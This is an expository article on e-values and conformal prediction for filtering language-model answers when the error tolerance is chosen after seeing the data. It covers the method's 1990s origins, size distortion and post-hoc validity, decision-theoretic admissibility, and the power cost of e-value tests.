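# E-values and e-scores for controlling errors in language model outputs when the tolerance is chosen afterwards

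## Background: error tolerances, p-values, e-values and the first conformal predictors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that guarantees an error rate for the output of any predictive model. Applied to a language model, it filters the answers. The user chooses a tolerance level $\alpha$, the error rate they will accept (0.05, say), and the filter keeps only answers that look reliable enough, so that the chance of letting a wrong one through is at most $\alpha$. The guarantee holds only if users fix $\alpha$ before they see the answers or their scores, a condition they easily break. Another kind of statistic, the e-value, supports a weaker guarantee for users who choose $\alpha$ later. Under this guarantee, the expected size distortion, which is the average ratio of actual error to stated tolerance, is at most 1. One group of researchers developed both versions of conformal prediction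 in the late 1990s, starting with the one that uses e-values.

### The filter and its errors

Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, illustrate the task with a school math problem. Seth is twice as old as Brooke, and in two years their ages will add up to 28. How old is Seth? The language model reasons in five steps, and a mistake in the third makes the later steps wrong too. They split the response into five candidate answers: the first step alone, the first two steps, and so on up to the full response. The first two candidates are correct and the other three are wrong, but the user doesn't know this.

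A scoring rule gives every candidate a non-negative number, low if the candidate looks correct, and the user keeps the candidates whose number is at most $\alpha$. An error happens when the user keeps at least one incorrect answer. Keeping one wrong candidate counts the same as keeping three, and dropping a correct one does not count at all. The requirement is

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the user keeps at least one incorrect answer}) \le \alpha .$$

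A filter that throws everything away satisfies this trivially. Of two filters that satisfy it, the user will want the one that keeps more.

To produce such numbers, the method needs calibration data, which are $n$ prompts with model answers that a person or a checking program has already labelled correct or incorrect. The method compares each new answer with these examples. The comparison is fair only if the calibration prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them in any way would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. Cards from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although they are not independent (after one ace, another is less likely), so exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent sampling from one source. It fails if someone calibrates on primary-school arithmetic and then asks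 about tax law, and the resulting numbers may not reveal the failure.

### P-values and e-values

Deciding whether to keep an answer is a test of the hypothesis that the answer is incorrect. A user who keeps the answer rejects that hypothesis, and makes an error if the answer is incorrect.

A p-value is a number $P$, computed from the data, that satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(P \le \alpha) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ fixed in advance}$$

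when the hypothesis is true. Small values count against the hypothesis. An e-value is a non-negative number $E$ whose average is at most 1, $\mathbb{E}[E] \le 1$, when the hypothesis is true, and here large values count against it. The name is recent. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, put it at roughly five years old, though they find the same object at work, explicitly or implicitly, through the better part of a century of statistics and probability theory.

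One can picture an e-value as the prize on a lottery ticket. The ticket costs £1, and if the hypothesis is true the average prize is no more than £1, so the lottery is fair or worse. Someone who buys a ticket and wins £20 has some reason to doubt the hypothesis. How much reason follows from Markov's inequality, which takes two lines to prove. Let $c$ be any positive constant. When $E \ge c$, $E$ is of course at least $c$, and otherwise it is at least 0, so $E$ is never smaller than $c$ times the indicator of the event $E \ge c$ (the indicator is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not). Taking averages on both sides gives

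$$1 \ge \mathbb{E}[E] \ge c \cdot \mathbb{P}(E \ge c), \qquad \text{and with } c = 1/\alpha: \qquad \mathbb{P}(E \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha .$$

A user who rejects only when the e-value $E$ is at least $1/\alpha$ (20 for a tolerance of 0.05) therefore errs with probability at most $\alpha$, so $1/E$ is a p-value.

Rejecting when an e-value $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$ is often stricter than necessary. For a given $\alpha$, Markov's inequality holds with equality only if $E$ equals $1/\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$ and is 0 otherwise. Such an e-value is just a rescaled accept-or-reject test. An e-value that spreads over many values has a true error probability below $\alpha$ at that threshold, sometimes far below, and the user gains nothing from the unused tolerance.

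### The ratio and the rank

Both conformal constructions start from non-negative raw scores, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the calibration examples and $s_{n+1}$ for the new one. A large $s_{n+1}$ would be unexpected if the hypothesis were true. For model answers, the raw score measures how correct an answer looks, and each calibration prompt contributes the highest score among its wrong answers. If the filter drops the highest-scoring wrong answer to the new prompt, it drops the other wrong answers too, so a bound for that answer applies to the whole filter. If the scoring rule treats all prompts alike, exchangeable prompts give exchangeable raw scores.

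The older construction, from a 1998 paper by Alex Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik, is the ratio e-value:

$$E = \frac{(n+1)\, s_{n+1}}{s_1 + \dots + s_n + s_{n+1}} .$$

This is the new score divided by the average of all $n+1$ scores. *Enhancing Conformal Prediction Using E-Test Statistics* (Balinsky and Balinsky, 2024) gives a short proof that it is an e-value. Write $E_i$ for the same ratio with $s_i$ in the numerator instead of $s_{n+1}$. The $n+1$ ratios always add up to $n+1$ (if every score is 0, each ratio is defined to be 1). Under exchangeability they all have the same distribution, so each has expected value 1, the largest that the definition of an e-value allows.

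The later construction, now standard, is the rank p-value:

$$P = \frac{\#\{\, i \le n+1 : s_i \ge s_{n+1} \,\}}{n+1} ,$$

the share of all the scores, the new one included, that are at least as large as the new one. To see that it is a p-value, fix $\alpha$ and let $k$ be the largest whole number not exceeding $\alpha(n+1)$. The event $P \le \alpha$ means that at most $k$ scores are as large as $s_{n+1}$ or larger. Call any score with this property extreme. There can be at most $k$ extreme scores: take the smallest of them, and all the others are at least as large as it is, so if there were more than $k$ it would not be extreme. Under exchangeability the new score is no likelier to be among the extreme ones than any other, so its probability of being extreme is at most $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$.

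Both proofs treat the new example as interchangeable with the calibration examples, and the result is an average over random draws of the whole collection. Statisticians call such a guarantee marginal. A marginal guarantee of 5% holds on average over new prompts and calibration sets, but may fail badly for a recognisable subset of them. For example, if three quarters of a user's prompts are easy and the filter errs on 1% of those and 17% of the rest, the overall error rate is 5%, but someone who asks only hard questions sees a rate of 17%. An unlucky draw of calibration prompts can likewise leave a filter with a true error rate above $\alpha$ for as long as it stays in use. The guarantee also does not apply to individual scores, so a p-value of 0.03 on an answer does not mean that the answer has a 3% chance of being wrong.

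The e-value's guarantee is marginal in the same way. In *Conformal e-prediction* (2020, last revised April 2025), Vovk gives the example of predictions about people, where the average e-value could differ greatly between men and women. For p-values, the usual fix is to calibrate each group separately, which requires groups that do not overlap. E-values can be required to average 1 within several overlapping groups at once, because each requirement adds only one linear condition on the scores. Vovk counts this among the advantages of e-values. The guarantee still covers only groups listed beforehand.

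### A worked example, and why ranks are better at a fixed tolerance

Take four calibration examples with raw scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that $n+1 = 5$. If the new score is 10, only the new score itself is that large, and $P = 1/5 = 0.2$. The ratio is $5 \times 10 / (1+2+3+4+10) = 2.5$, so $1/E = 0.4$. If the new score is 40, the rank has not moved and $P$ is still 0.2, while the ratio becomes $5 \times 40/50 = 4$ and $1/E$ falls to 0.25. A few more values show the pattern:

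| New raw score | Rank p-value | Ratio e-value | 1/e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 4.88 | 0.205 |

A user who fixed $\alpha = 0.4$ in advance rejects the hypothesis for any new score above 3 when using ranks, but only for a score of at least 10 when using the ratio. At $\alpha = 0.2$, any score above 4 is enough with ranks, but no score is enough with the ratio, because $E$ approaches 5 without reaching it. Neither the rank p-value nor $1/E$ can fall below $1/(n+1)$, so both methods need many calibration examples when the tolerance is small.

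In every row $1/E$ is larger than $P$, and this is no accident of the numbers chosen. Let $U$ be the count of scores at least as large as $s_{n+1}$. Those $U$ scores alone add up to at least $U s_{n+1}$, so the sum of all of them does too. Dividing by $(n+1)s_{n+1}$ gives

$$\frac{1}{E} = \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_{n+1}}{(n+1)\,s_{n+1}} \;\ge\; \frac{U}{n+1} = P .$$

At a fixed $\alpha$, the rank rejects everything that the ratio rejects. In the filter for model answers, rejecting means keeping an answer, so the rank keeps every answer that the ratio keeps and usually some more. In its original setting, conformal prediction outputs a prediction set, which lists the labels that the test did not reject for a new object. Vovk proves in an appendix that the rank gives the smaller sets there. He adds that the ratio's sets are typically strictly larger than necessary unless the scores come close to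 taking only the values 0 and $1/\alpha$, for which Markov's inequality is exact.

Balinsky and Balinsky compared the two methods on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a small neural network on 60,000 images and reached 98.17% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. Their raw score for an image with a proposed label was the network's loss, a penalty that is large when the network gives the label a low probability. They calibrated on half of the test images and made prediction sets for the other half at $\alpha = 0.05$. The rank method excluded any label with a loss above 0.0247, while the ratio method excluded only labels with a loss of 1.5002 or more. With the rank method, 4,762 images got exactly one label and 238 got none. With the ratio method, 4,944 images got exactly one label, 56 got more than one, and none got an empty set.

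An empty set always misses the true label, so the rank method erred on at least 238 of 5,000 images, or 4.8%, although the network itself picks the wrong digit less than 2% of the time. The rank method used its whole allowance of error, as it is designed to, and its sets were smaller partly because some were empty. Whether that is better than 56 images with an extra label depends on how the sets will be used. The ratio is cautious because its threshold rises with the average calibration loss, which a few large losses can raise. Its threshold of 1.5002 corresponds to an average loss of about 0.075, three times the loss that 95% of the calibration images stay under, so a small number of badly misread digits must have pulled the average up. The rank threshold would have been the same if those few losses had been a hundred times larger.

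Because $P$ depends only on the new score's rank, it stays at $1/(n+1)$ once the new score exceeds every calibration score, no matter how large the score is. Scores of 5 and 40 therefore give the same $P$, whereas the ratio is 0.60 for 5 and 0.25 for 40. This extra information is no use to someone with a single fixed $\alpha$, who only needs to know which side of $\alpha$ each answer falls on.

### From support vectors to ranks

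Conformal prediction began with e-values and moved to p-values later, though most people now learn about p-values first. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) dates the invention to 1996–1999 and says that Vovk, Gammerman, Vapnik and Craig Saunders worked first with e-values and then with p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) names two papers, from 1998 and 1999, as the earliest to describe a form of the method, and both support this order.

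*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) describes the first conformal predictor, using an algorithm from a technical report that Gammerman wrote in December 1996. The method sorts objects into two classes with a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the classes. Only some of the training examples determine where the boundary lies, and these are called support vectors. To classify a new object, the method adds it to the training set twice, once with each possible label, and fits the machine both times. An example's raw score is 1 if it is a support vector and 0 if it is not. With $n$ training examples, the ratio e-value of the new object under a given label is $n+1$ divided by the number of support vectors if the object is a support vector, and 0 otherwise. If 5% of the examples are support vectors and the new object is one of them, the e-value is 20,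 and that label looks doubtful.

Gammerman and colleagues called an e-value a "measure of impossibility" and its reciprocal the "incertitude" of a prediction, which they explained with the £1 lottery ticket. They also derived the guarantee for a fixed threshold $\epsilon$: the probability that a prediction is wrong and has an incertitude of at most $\epsilon$ is at most $\epsilon$. They credited the inequality to Chebyshev. They assumed independent examples from a single source, but remarked near the end that they had used only exchangeability.

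Gammerman and colleagues tested the method on images of the digits 2 and 7 from US postal data, using 800 for training and 100 for testing. Incertitudes were typically between 0.05 and 0.10. The new method made 5 mistakes and left one image undecided, so it classified the images less accurately than the plain support vector machine, which made only one mistake. The researchers therefore used the support vector machine to make the predictions and the e-value only to measure how much confidence each prediction deserved.

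With scores of 0 and 1, the ratio and the rank agree. If the new example scores 1, the number of scores at least as large is the number of support vectors, and $P$ and $1/E$ both equal that number divided by $n+1$. The method that the group ran in 1998 therefore gave, in effect, both a p-value and an e-value, and the two differ only for graded scores. In the paper's closing discussion, Gammerman and colleagues expected that in very large data sets a wrong label could distort the fit so much that many more examples would become support vectors, which would shrink the evidence against that label. As a remedy they proposed graded scores. Each example would be weighted by its Lagrange multiplier, which measures how strongly it holds the boundary in place, after applying a non-decreasing function $f$ with $f(0) = 0$. Their formula is the general ratio e-value, but they reported no experiments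 with it.

Those came a year later, when Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders (1999), in *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness*, returned to the digits 2 and 7 with 400 training images. They measured confidence as one minus $1/E$ for the label that the method did not choose. The test images fell into two clusters. Average confidence in the larger one was 0.90 when the scores were 0 or 1, 0.993 when they were the multipliers and 0.997 when they were the squared multipliers. All three choices give valid e-values, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. Vovk and colleagues wrote that it was not clear which function to choose for such problems. They replaced the ratio with the new multiplier's rank divided by $n+1$, which raised average confidence in the larger cluster to 0.998. No method of either kind could have given higher average confidence with 400 training images, because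 the smallest possible value of $P$ or $1/E$ was 1/401, or about 0.0025.

Using the rank removes the choice of scale, because a strictly increasing function does not change the order of the scores, as Balinsky and Balinsky also point out. In the worked example, squaring the scores turns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 into 1, 4, 9, 16 and 100. The p-value stays at 0.2, while $1/E$ drops from 0.4 to $130/500 = 0.26$. A user of the ratio has to choose a scale for the scores beforehand, and may choose a poor one. This seems to explain the switch in 1999 better than a general preference for p-values, which that paper does not express. It presents p-values and e-values side by side, calls e-values "lotteries", and describes them as very convenient for predicting quantities rather than classes.

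Conformal e-prediction dropped out of sight after 1999, and Vovk offers two reasons. The first is that validity is easy to state for sets built on ranks. Their probability of error is at most $\alpha$, which he finds first stated clearly in 2001. The condition on e-values has no equally simple translation into error probabilities that does not weaken it a great deal. The second reason is a 2002 theorem about using the rank-based method repeatedly, with the true label revealed after each prediction. If ties between ranks are broken at random, the errors at different steps are independent, so a 5% chance of error at each step becomes a 5% frequency of errors in the long run. Without independence, a method with a 5% chance of error at each step could be wrong at every step with probability 5% and never wrong otherwise. E-values at successive steps are not independent, and they keep only part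 of this property. If the examples are independent draws from one source and the e-values have an upper bound, the long-run average of the e-values for the true labels is at most 1.

Later papers that used the ratio often did not cite its origins in the 1990s. Balinsky and Balinsky present it as their main theorem, and none of their four references is from that decade. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, call it the "soft-rank e-variable" and trace it to work from 2022 onwards. Dhillon and colleagues credit the 1998 paper for the form of their own scores. This credit looks right, because that paper gives the general formula in its remarks on support vectors.

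In his own reassessment Vovk concedes that the simple statement about error probability is a clear advantage of the rank. He also explains why e-values do so poorly when one judges them by that statement. For any non-negative $E$,

$$\mathbb{E}[E] = \int_0^\infty \mathbb{P}(E \ge c)\, dc .$$

An average of at most 1 therefore means that the error probabilities, added up over all thresholds $c$, total at most 1. Markov's inequality gives only the weaker result that each probability is at most $1/c$, and the total of $1/c$ over all thresholds above 1 is infinite. The rank p-value satisfies each of these separate bounds but not the bound on the total. When there are no ties, the average of $1/P$ under exchangeability is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{n+1}$, which is 2.28 for the four calibration examples above and about 9.1 for the 5,000 images that Balinsky and Balinsky used. The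 ratio e-value averages exactly 1 in both cases.

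## 2019 to 2025: statisticians allow the error level to be chosen after the data

The average of $1/P$ measures how far stated error rates can mislead when researchers choose the tolerance level after seeing a p-value. Statisticians worked this out for ordinary hypothesis tests, where they call the tolerance level the significance level, or just the level. They also found that e-values are the statistics that allow this late choice.

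### Rejecting at level p

Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, describe an epidemiologist who tests a new drug without choosing a level beforehand. If the p-value is 0.01, she rejects the hypothesis of no effect at level 0.01, and if it is 0.05, she rejects at level 0.05. If she does this for any p-value up to 0.10 and the drug has no effect, she rejects with probability 0.10, although the level she reports may be smaller. The definition of a p-value limits the probability of a false rejection only for levels fixed in advance, and she chooses hers after seeing the data.

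Researchers often choose the error level after seeing the data. Ramdas and Wang point to social science papers in which researchers first compute p-values and then add asterisks to show the levels at which they can reject the null hypothesis. Under the theory that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1920s and 1930s, a researcher must fix the level in advance to claim anything from a p-value. If that level is 0.05, a p-value of one in a million supports no stronger claim than a p-value of 0.04.

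People can have legitimate reasons to change the level after seeing the data. In *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, Grünwald (2024) imagines a company that finds two independent studies of a medicine, both 15 years old. Each rejected the hypothesis of no efficacy at level 0.05, with a p-value below 0.01. The medicine was too expensive to make at the time, but production is now cheap, and the company would go ahead if the studies had used a level of 0.01. It can safely use the small p-values to justify going ahead only if its new question arose independently of the old results, and in practice nobody can say how the question would have changed if the results had been different.

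### Size distortion

Koning (2025), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, calculates the error rates when a researcher chooses between two levels after seeing the p-value. She claims significance at the 1% level if the p-value is at most 0.01, and otherwise uses the 5% level. If the null hypothesis is true and the test is exact, the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. She chooses 1% only when the p-value is small enough to reject at that level, so she rejects every time she chooses it, and her error rate at that level is 100%. When she chooses 5%, the p-value is above 0.01, and she rejects if it is at most 0.05, which happens with probability $0.04/0.99$, or about 4%.

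Statisticians call the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis the size of a test. Koning defines the size distortion as the ratio of the actual error rate to the stated level. If $\tilde\alpha$ is a level that may depend on the data, the size distortion at a particular value $a$ is

$$\frac{\mathbb{P}(P \le \tilde\alpha \mid \tilde\alpha = a)}{a} .$$

In the example this is 100 at the 1% level and about 0.81 at the 5% level. The expected size distortion weights each ratio by how often the researcher ends up at that level, which gives $0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 0.81 = 1.8$. Koning also writes it in a simpler form:

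$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{P \le \tilde\alpha\}}{\tilde\alpha}\right] .$$

In this form, every false rejection counts as one divided by the level that the researcher stated, and any other outcome counts as zero. A false claim at 5% adds 20 and a false claim at 1% adds 100. The researcher makes the first kind of error 4% of the time and the second kind 1% of the time, so the average is $0.04 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 100$, which is again 1.8. When the level is fixed in advance, requiring this average to be at most 1 is the ordinary definition of a p-value. Koning's researcher still has an overall error rate of 5%, because she rejects exactly when the p-value is at most 0.05, but she wrongly labels some of those rejections 1%.

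Koning stresses that dividing the error rate by the level is a choice. One could subtract the level instead, but subtraction would treat an actual error rate of 2% at a stated 1% the same as 11% at a stated 10%, because both are one percentage point too high. He thinks most users would find the doubling from 1% to 2% far more serious.

Hemerik and Koning (2025), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, apply the same calculation to a live dispute. In 2018, 72 scientists proposed lowering the threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. If some journals follow and others do not, a researcher who finds a p-value of 0.003 can send the paper to a strict journal, and one who finds 0.03 can pick a lenient one. With two available levels $a_1 < a_2$, the expected size distortion is

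$$a_1 \cdot \frac{1}{a_1} + (a_2 - a_1) \cdot \frac{1}{a_2} = 1 + \frac{a_2 - a_1}{a_2} ,$$

which is 1.9 for 0.005 and 0.05. Hemerik and Koning argue that significance tests have worked in practice because nearly everyone in a field uses the same level, so that nobody's level depends on the data. On this view a partial move to 0.005 could do harm even though 0.005 is the stricter standard. They suggest that researchers could register the level before the experiment, switch to e-values, or use Bayesian methods, which need no level but do need a prior.

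With two levels, the expected size distortion cannot exceed 2, but each further level adds to it. For one, two and three asterisks at 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, the same sum is $0.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.7$. Hemerik and Koning also consider a researcher who may state any level up to a ceiling $C$. She states the p-value if it is below $C$, and $C$ otherwise. Her expected size distortion is $\int_0^C dx/x$, which is infinite however low $C$ is, because p-values very close to zero are rare but each count as $1/p$. If a user instead takes a conformal p-value as the tolerance, the expected size distortion is finite, because that p-value has a smallest possible value. The expected distortion still grows slowly with the amount of calibration data.

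### The average or the maximum

In an average, small distortions at some levels can offset a large one at another. Koning nevertheless rejects requiring a size distortion of at most 1 at every level the researcher might state, because that would forbid even plainly cautious behaviour. Suppose a researcher could have used the 1% level throughout. When the p-value is at most 0.01, she instead reports a rejection at 2%. Otherwise she keeps the level at 1% and does not reject. She rejects in the same cases as a 1% test and makes a weaker claim each time. Yet she states 2% only when she rejects, so under a true hypothesis the error rate among those claims is 100%, and the size distortion at that level is 50. Her expected size distortion is $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$, which reflects her caution.

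The maximum size distortion is also unstable. It equals 1 with a fixed level of 5% and an exact p-value. If the researcher instead states a level of 4.999% whenever the p-value is at most 4.999%, and 5% otherwise, the maximum jumps to about 20, while the expected size distortion rises only to 1.0002. Koning shows that the maximum stays at or below 1 for every way of choosing the level only if the p-value never falls below 1, in which case the researcher could not reject at any level of interest.

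These examples are strong evidence against using the maximum, but they do not prove that the average is the right choice. Under the average bound, a reader who sees a single claim labelled 1% knows only that claims with that label must be rare if they are badly wrong. In 2026, Koning gave axioms for his choice. A rival criterion, the expected-level bound, compares the overall error probability with the average stated tolerance.

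### Which p-values allow any choice

A conservative enough p-value can keep the expected size distortion at or below 1 for a particular way of choosing the level. If a p-value is uniform half the time and equal to 1 the other half, Koning's rule with 1% and 5% has an expected size distortion of 0.9 instead of 1.8. Koning calls a p-value post-hoc valid if the expected size distortion is at most 1 for every rule for choosing the level from the data, including rules that the researcher could not describe.

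Checking every rule looks hopeless, but one rule is always the worst. Fix the data, and therefore $P$. If the researcher states a level below $P$, she does not reject, and the contribution to the average is 0. If she states a level $\alpha$ of at least $P$, she rejects, and the contribution is $1/\alpha$, which is largest when $\alpha = P$. For every rule, then,

$$\frac{\mathbf{1}\{P \le \tilde\alpha\}}{\tilde\alpha} \le \frac{1}{P} , \qquad \text{with equality if } \tilde\alpha = P .$$

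If we average both sides, we find that no rule has an expected size distortion above $\mathbb{E}[1/P]$, and a researcher who rejects at level $P$ reaches this bound. So $P$ is post-hoc valid if and only if $\mathbb{E}[1/P] \le 1$, that is, if and only if $1/P$ is an e-value.

Anyone who has an e-value $E$ may therefore look at it, choose a level $\alpha$, and reject if $E \ge 1/\alpha$. The chosen level can even be the p-value $1/E$ itself. Ramdas and Wang compare an e-value of 25 with a p-value of 0.04. The e-value is much stronger evidence, even though $1/25 = 0.04$. A researcher with the e-value can reject at 0.05 or 0.04 without having planned either level, but with the p-value she can reject at 0.05 only if she fixed that level before seeing the data.

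Post-hoc p-values sometimes exceed 1. Koning's condition requires the average of $1/P$ to be at most 1, and if $P$ never exceeded 1, that would be possible only if $P$ were always exactly 1. Ramdas and Wang show that values above 1 matter only at levels above 1. In practice, one can therefore cap the reciprocal of an e-value at 1. For example, an e-value might be 20 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so that its reciprocal is 0.05 or infinity. Replacing infinity with 1 raises the average of $1/P$ from 1 to 1.95, which breaks Koning's condition but adds no rejections at any level below 1.

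The guarantee bounds a long-run average score, not the probability of an error. Suppose someone runs many independent experiments, chooses each level $\alpha$ after seeing the data, and scores each false rejection as $1/\alpha$ and everything else as 0. She can expect her average score to be at most 1 in the long run, but she should not expect to err in 5% of the cases where she states 5%. Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) explain this for confidence intervals in *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference*, and the same interpretation applies to tests.

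One direction of Koning's equivalence was known earlier. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proved that Markov's inequality still holds when the threshold depends on the data. For an e-value $E$ and any non-negative threshold $T$ computed from the data,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,T \cdot \mathbf{1}\{E \ge T\}\,\big] \le \mathbb{E}[E] \le 1 ,$$

by the same argument as for a fixed threshold. Setting $T = 1/\tilde\alpha$ gives the bound on expected size distortion. Wang and Ramdas needed the lemma, which reached print in 2022, for tests of many hypotheses at once, where the threshold for each e-value depends on all the others and the aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong items among those accepted. The matching statement for p-values holds without a correction only if the p-values depend on one another in a particular positive way.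 In their large-sample paper, Chugg and colleagues credit this lemma as the first proof that thresholds on e-values give post-hoc control, after work by Eugene Katsevich and Ramdas that used e-values implicitly. Koning's own addition is the converse, that no other p-values will do.

### When errors have different costs

Grünwald arrived at e-values by considering how much loss each error causes. In his main example, health officials can do nothing, vaccinate everyone over 60, vaccinate everyone over 40, or vaccinate the whole population. If the vaccine does not work well enough, these actions cause losses of 0, 20, 100 and 500 units, respectively. The officials want their average loss in that case (the risk) to be at most 1 unit. If vaccinating the over-60s were the only alternative to doing nothing, this would be an ordinary test at the 5% level, because a 5% chance of losing 20 units gives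 an average loss of 1 unit.

With a p-value, the natural rule is to take the most drastic action whose cost multiplied by $P$ is at most 1. The officials then vaccinate the over-60s when $P$ is at most 1/20, the over-40s when it is at most 1/100, and everyone when it is at most 1/500. If the vaccine does not work and $P$ is uniform, their average loss is

$$(0.05 - 0.01) \times 20 + (0.01 - 0.002) \times 100 + 0.002 \times 500 = 2.6 ,$$

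or 2.6 times what they permitted. Nobody in this example changed anything after seeing the data. The officials fixed the actions, the costs and the rule beforehand, and the rule fails simply because it offers more than two actions. The sum is the expected size distortion of a researcher who chooses among the levels 5%, 1% and 0.2%, since each cost is one divided by the corresponding level.

With an e-value $E$, the officials take the most drastic action whose loss is at most $E$. If the e-value is 150, for example, they may vaccinate the over-40s but not the whole population. Their loss never exceeds $E$, and $E$ averages at most 1 if the vaccine does not work, so in that case their average loss is also at most 1. This holds whichever actions are available, so the officials or someone else may draw up the list of actions after seeing the data.

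Grünwald's second example shows how such a late choice affects the p-value rule. A crisis team offers the officials only one action besides doing nothing. The loss from that action is 20 units if the p-value is above 0.02, 100 if it is between 0.001 and 0.02, and 500 if it is below 0.001. Grünwald puts the average loss at 3 units. He appears to count the loss of 100 for every p-value between 0.001 and 0.02, although under his rule the officials would act in that range only if the p-value were at most 0.01. Applied strictly, the rule gives an average loss of $0.6 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2$ units. Both averages exceed the officials' limit, and Grünwald shows that in both examples the average loss can grow without bound as more actions are added.

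### Which decision rules are worth considering

Grünwald calls a decision rule safe if its average loss under the hypothesis stays within the permitted risk even when the worst available list of actions turns up for each data set. If loss is measured in units of the permitted risk, a rule is safe exactly when its loss never exceeds some e-value. For a safe rule, the largest loss it could lead to on any list, taken separately for each data set, is such an e-value because it averages at most 1 under the hypothesis.

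Many safe rules are pointlessly timid. Doing nothing is always safe. Grünwald therefore looks for admissible rules, meaning safe rules that no other safe rule improves on. One rule improves on another if it never takes a less drastic action and sometimes takes a more drastic one, because drastic actions pay off more when the hypothesis is false. His theorem has two parts:

- Every admissible rule takes the most drastic action that some e-value permits.
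- A rule of this form is admissible if three conditions hold. All distributions covered by the hypothesis must agree on which events are impossible. The e-value must average exactly 1 under at least one of them. And for every value that the e-value can take, some available action must cost exactly that much.

The theorem does not specify which e-value to use. For example, let $E$ be 20 when $P \le 0.05$ and 0 otherwise. Officials who use this all-or-nothing e-value vaccinate the over-60s exactly when the classical 5% test rejects, and they never go further, even with a p-value of one in a million. Few people would want this rule in a pandemic, but it satisfies all three conditions and is admissible.

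Chugg, Lardy and colleagues discard more rules than Grünwald does. They discard a rule if a rival has a lower expected loss when the hypothesis is false, whereas Grünwald discards it only if a rival is at least as drastic with probability 1. They consider only whether to reject the hypothesis, and mainly the case where the hypothesis and the alternative are each a single distribution. They also specify the ways the data might determine the stakes, and whether a rule is admissible depends on which ways they include. The remaining rules must still come from e-values.

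How many rules are admissible depends on how the data may determine the stakes. If the data may determine them in any way, then under mild assumptions every test whose e-value averages exactly 1 is admissible, so the criterion barely narrows the choice. The criterion is more demanding for an analyst who expects the stakes to be fixed but wants protection in case they are not. She compares rules only at fixed stakes but still requires safety against every late choice. When there is only one possible loss, her admissible test is the most powerful test of Neyman and Pearson, so the post-hoc theory includes the classical one as a special case. Chugg and colleagues also tried comparing rules by their expected worst-case loss when the hypothesis is false, and found that no rule was then admissible.

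### The price at a fixed level

Allowing the error level to be chosen after the data reduces power, the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis. The likelihood ratio shows how much power is lost. It is the probability density of the data under the alternative, $p_1$, divided by their density under the hypothesis, $p_0$. Its average under the hypothesis is $\int p_0 \cdot (p_1/p_0) = \int p_1 = 1$, so it is an e-value, and the most powerful classical test also uses it.

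Koning's example uses a single observation from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 under the hypothesis and 1 under the alternative. At level 0.05, the classical test rejects when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 3.14, which happens when the observation is above 1.645. The e-value test rejects only when the ratio reaches 20, which requires an observation of about 3.50. If the mean is 1, the classical test rejects 26% of the time and the e-value test 0.6% of the time. If the mean is 0, the e-value test wrongly rejects about 0.02% of the time, far below the 5% allowed.

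This example is extreme because a single observation of this sort carries little information. With nine observations from the same distributions, the classical test has a power of 91% and the e-value test 69%. Grünwald finds a more moderate loss for confidence intervals for a normal mean. At the 95% level, intervals that remain valid when the level is chosen later are about 1.4 times as wide as standard ones, so matching the standard width takes roughly twice as much data. This is the best case, in which the sample size and level turn out as planned. The large-sample methods of Chugg and colleagues give tighter post-hoc intervals under weaker assumptions, but their guarantee holds only in the limit as the sample grows.

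Ramdas and Wang describe how to lower the threshold for an e-value when its distribution is known, which here gives a threshold of 3.14 for the likelihood ratio. The result is no longer an e-value test, because the e-value serves as an ordinary test statistic and the researcher must again fix the level in advance.

Users can choose the levels at which they give up power. The all-or-nothing e-value for 0.05 has the full classical power at that level but supports no claim at any smaller one. The likelihood ratio can support claims at many levels but has less power at each. Koning points out that the usual notion of power does not help with this choice, because a researcher who sets the level equal to the post-hoc p-value always rejects. He instead considers how small the post-hoc p-value tends to be when the hypothesis is false. The best choice then depends on how much the user values further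 reductions in the p-value. If every tenfold reduction is equally valuable, the best post-hoc p-value is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio.

### Turning a p-value into an e-value

Systematic work on e-values began only in 2019, and Grünwald warns that statisticians have p-values but no e-values yet for a very wide range of problems. In *E-values*, Vovk and Wang (2019) show how to convert between the two.

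A conversion from p-values to e-values is a decreasing function $f$ on the interval from 0 to 1, and Vovk and Wang show that it works for every p-value exactly when

$$\int_0^1 f(p)\, dp \le 1 .$$

If $P$ is uniform, the integral is the average of $f(P)$, so the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because any other p-value tends to be larger than a uniform one, which makes the average of the decreasing function $f$ smaller. A simple family is $f(p) = \kappa p^{\kappa - 1}$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\kappa = 1/2$ gives $E = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.01 then becomes an e-value of 5, and the smallest level at which the user can reject is $1/5 = 0.2$. To reject at 0.05 after this conversion, she would need a p-value of 0.000625.

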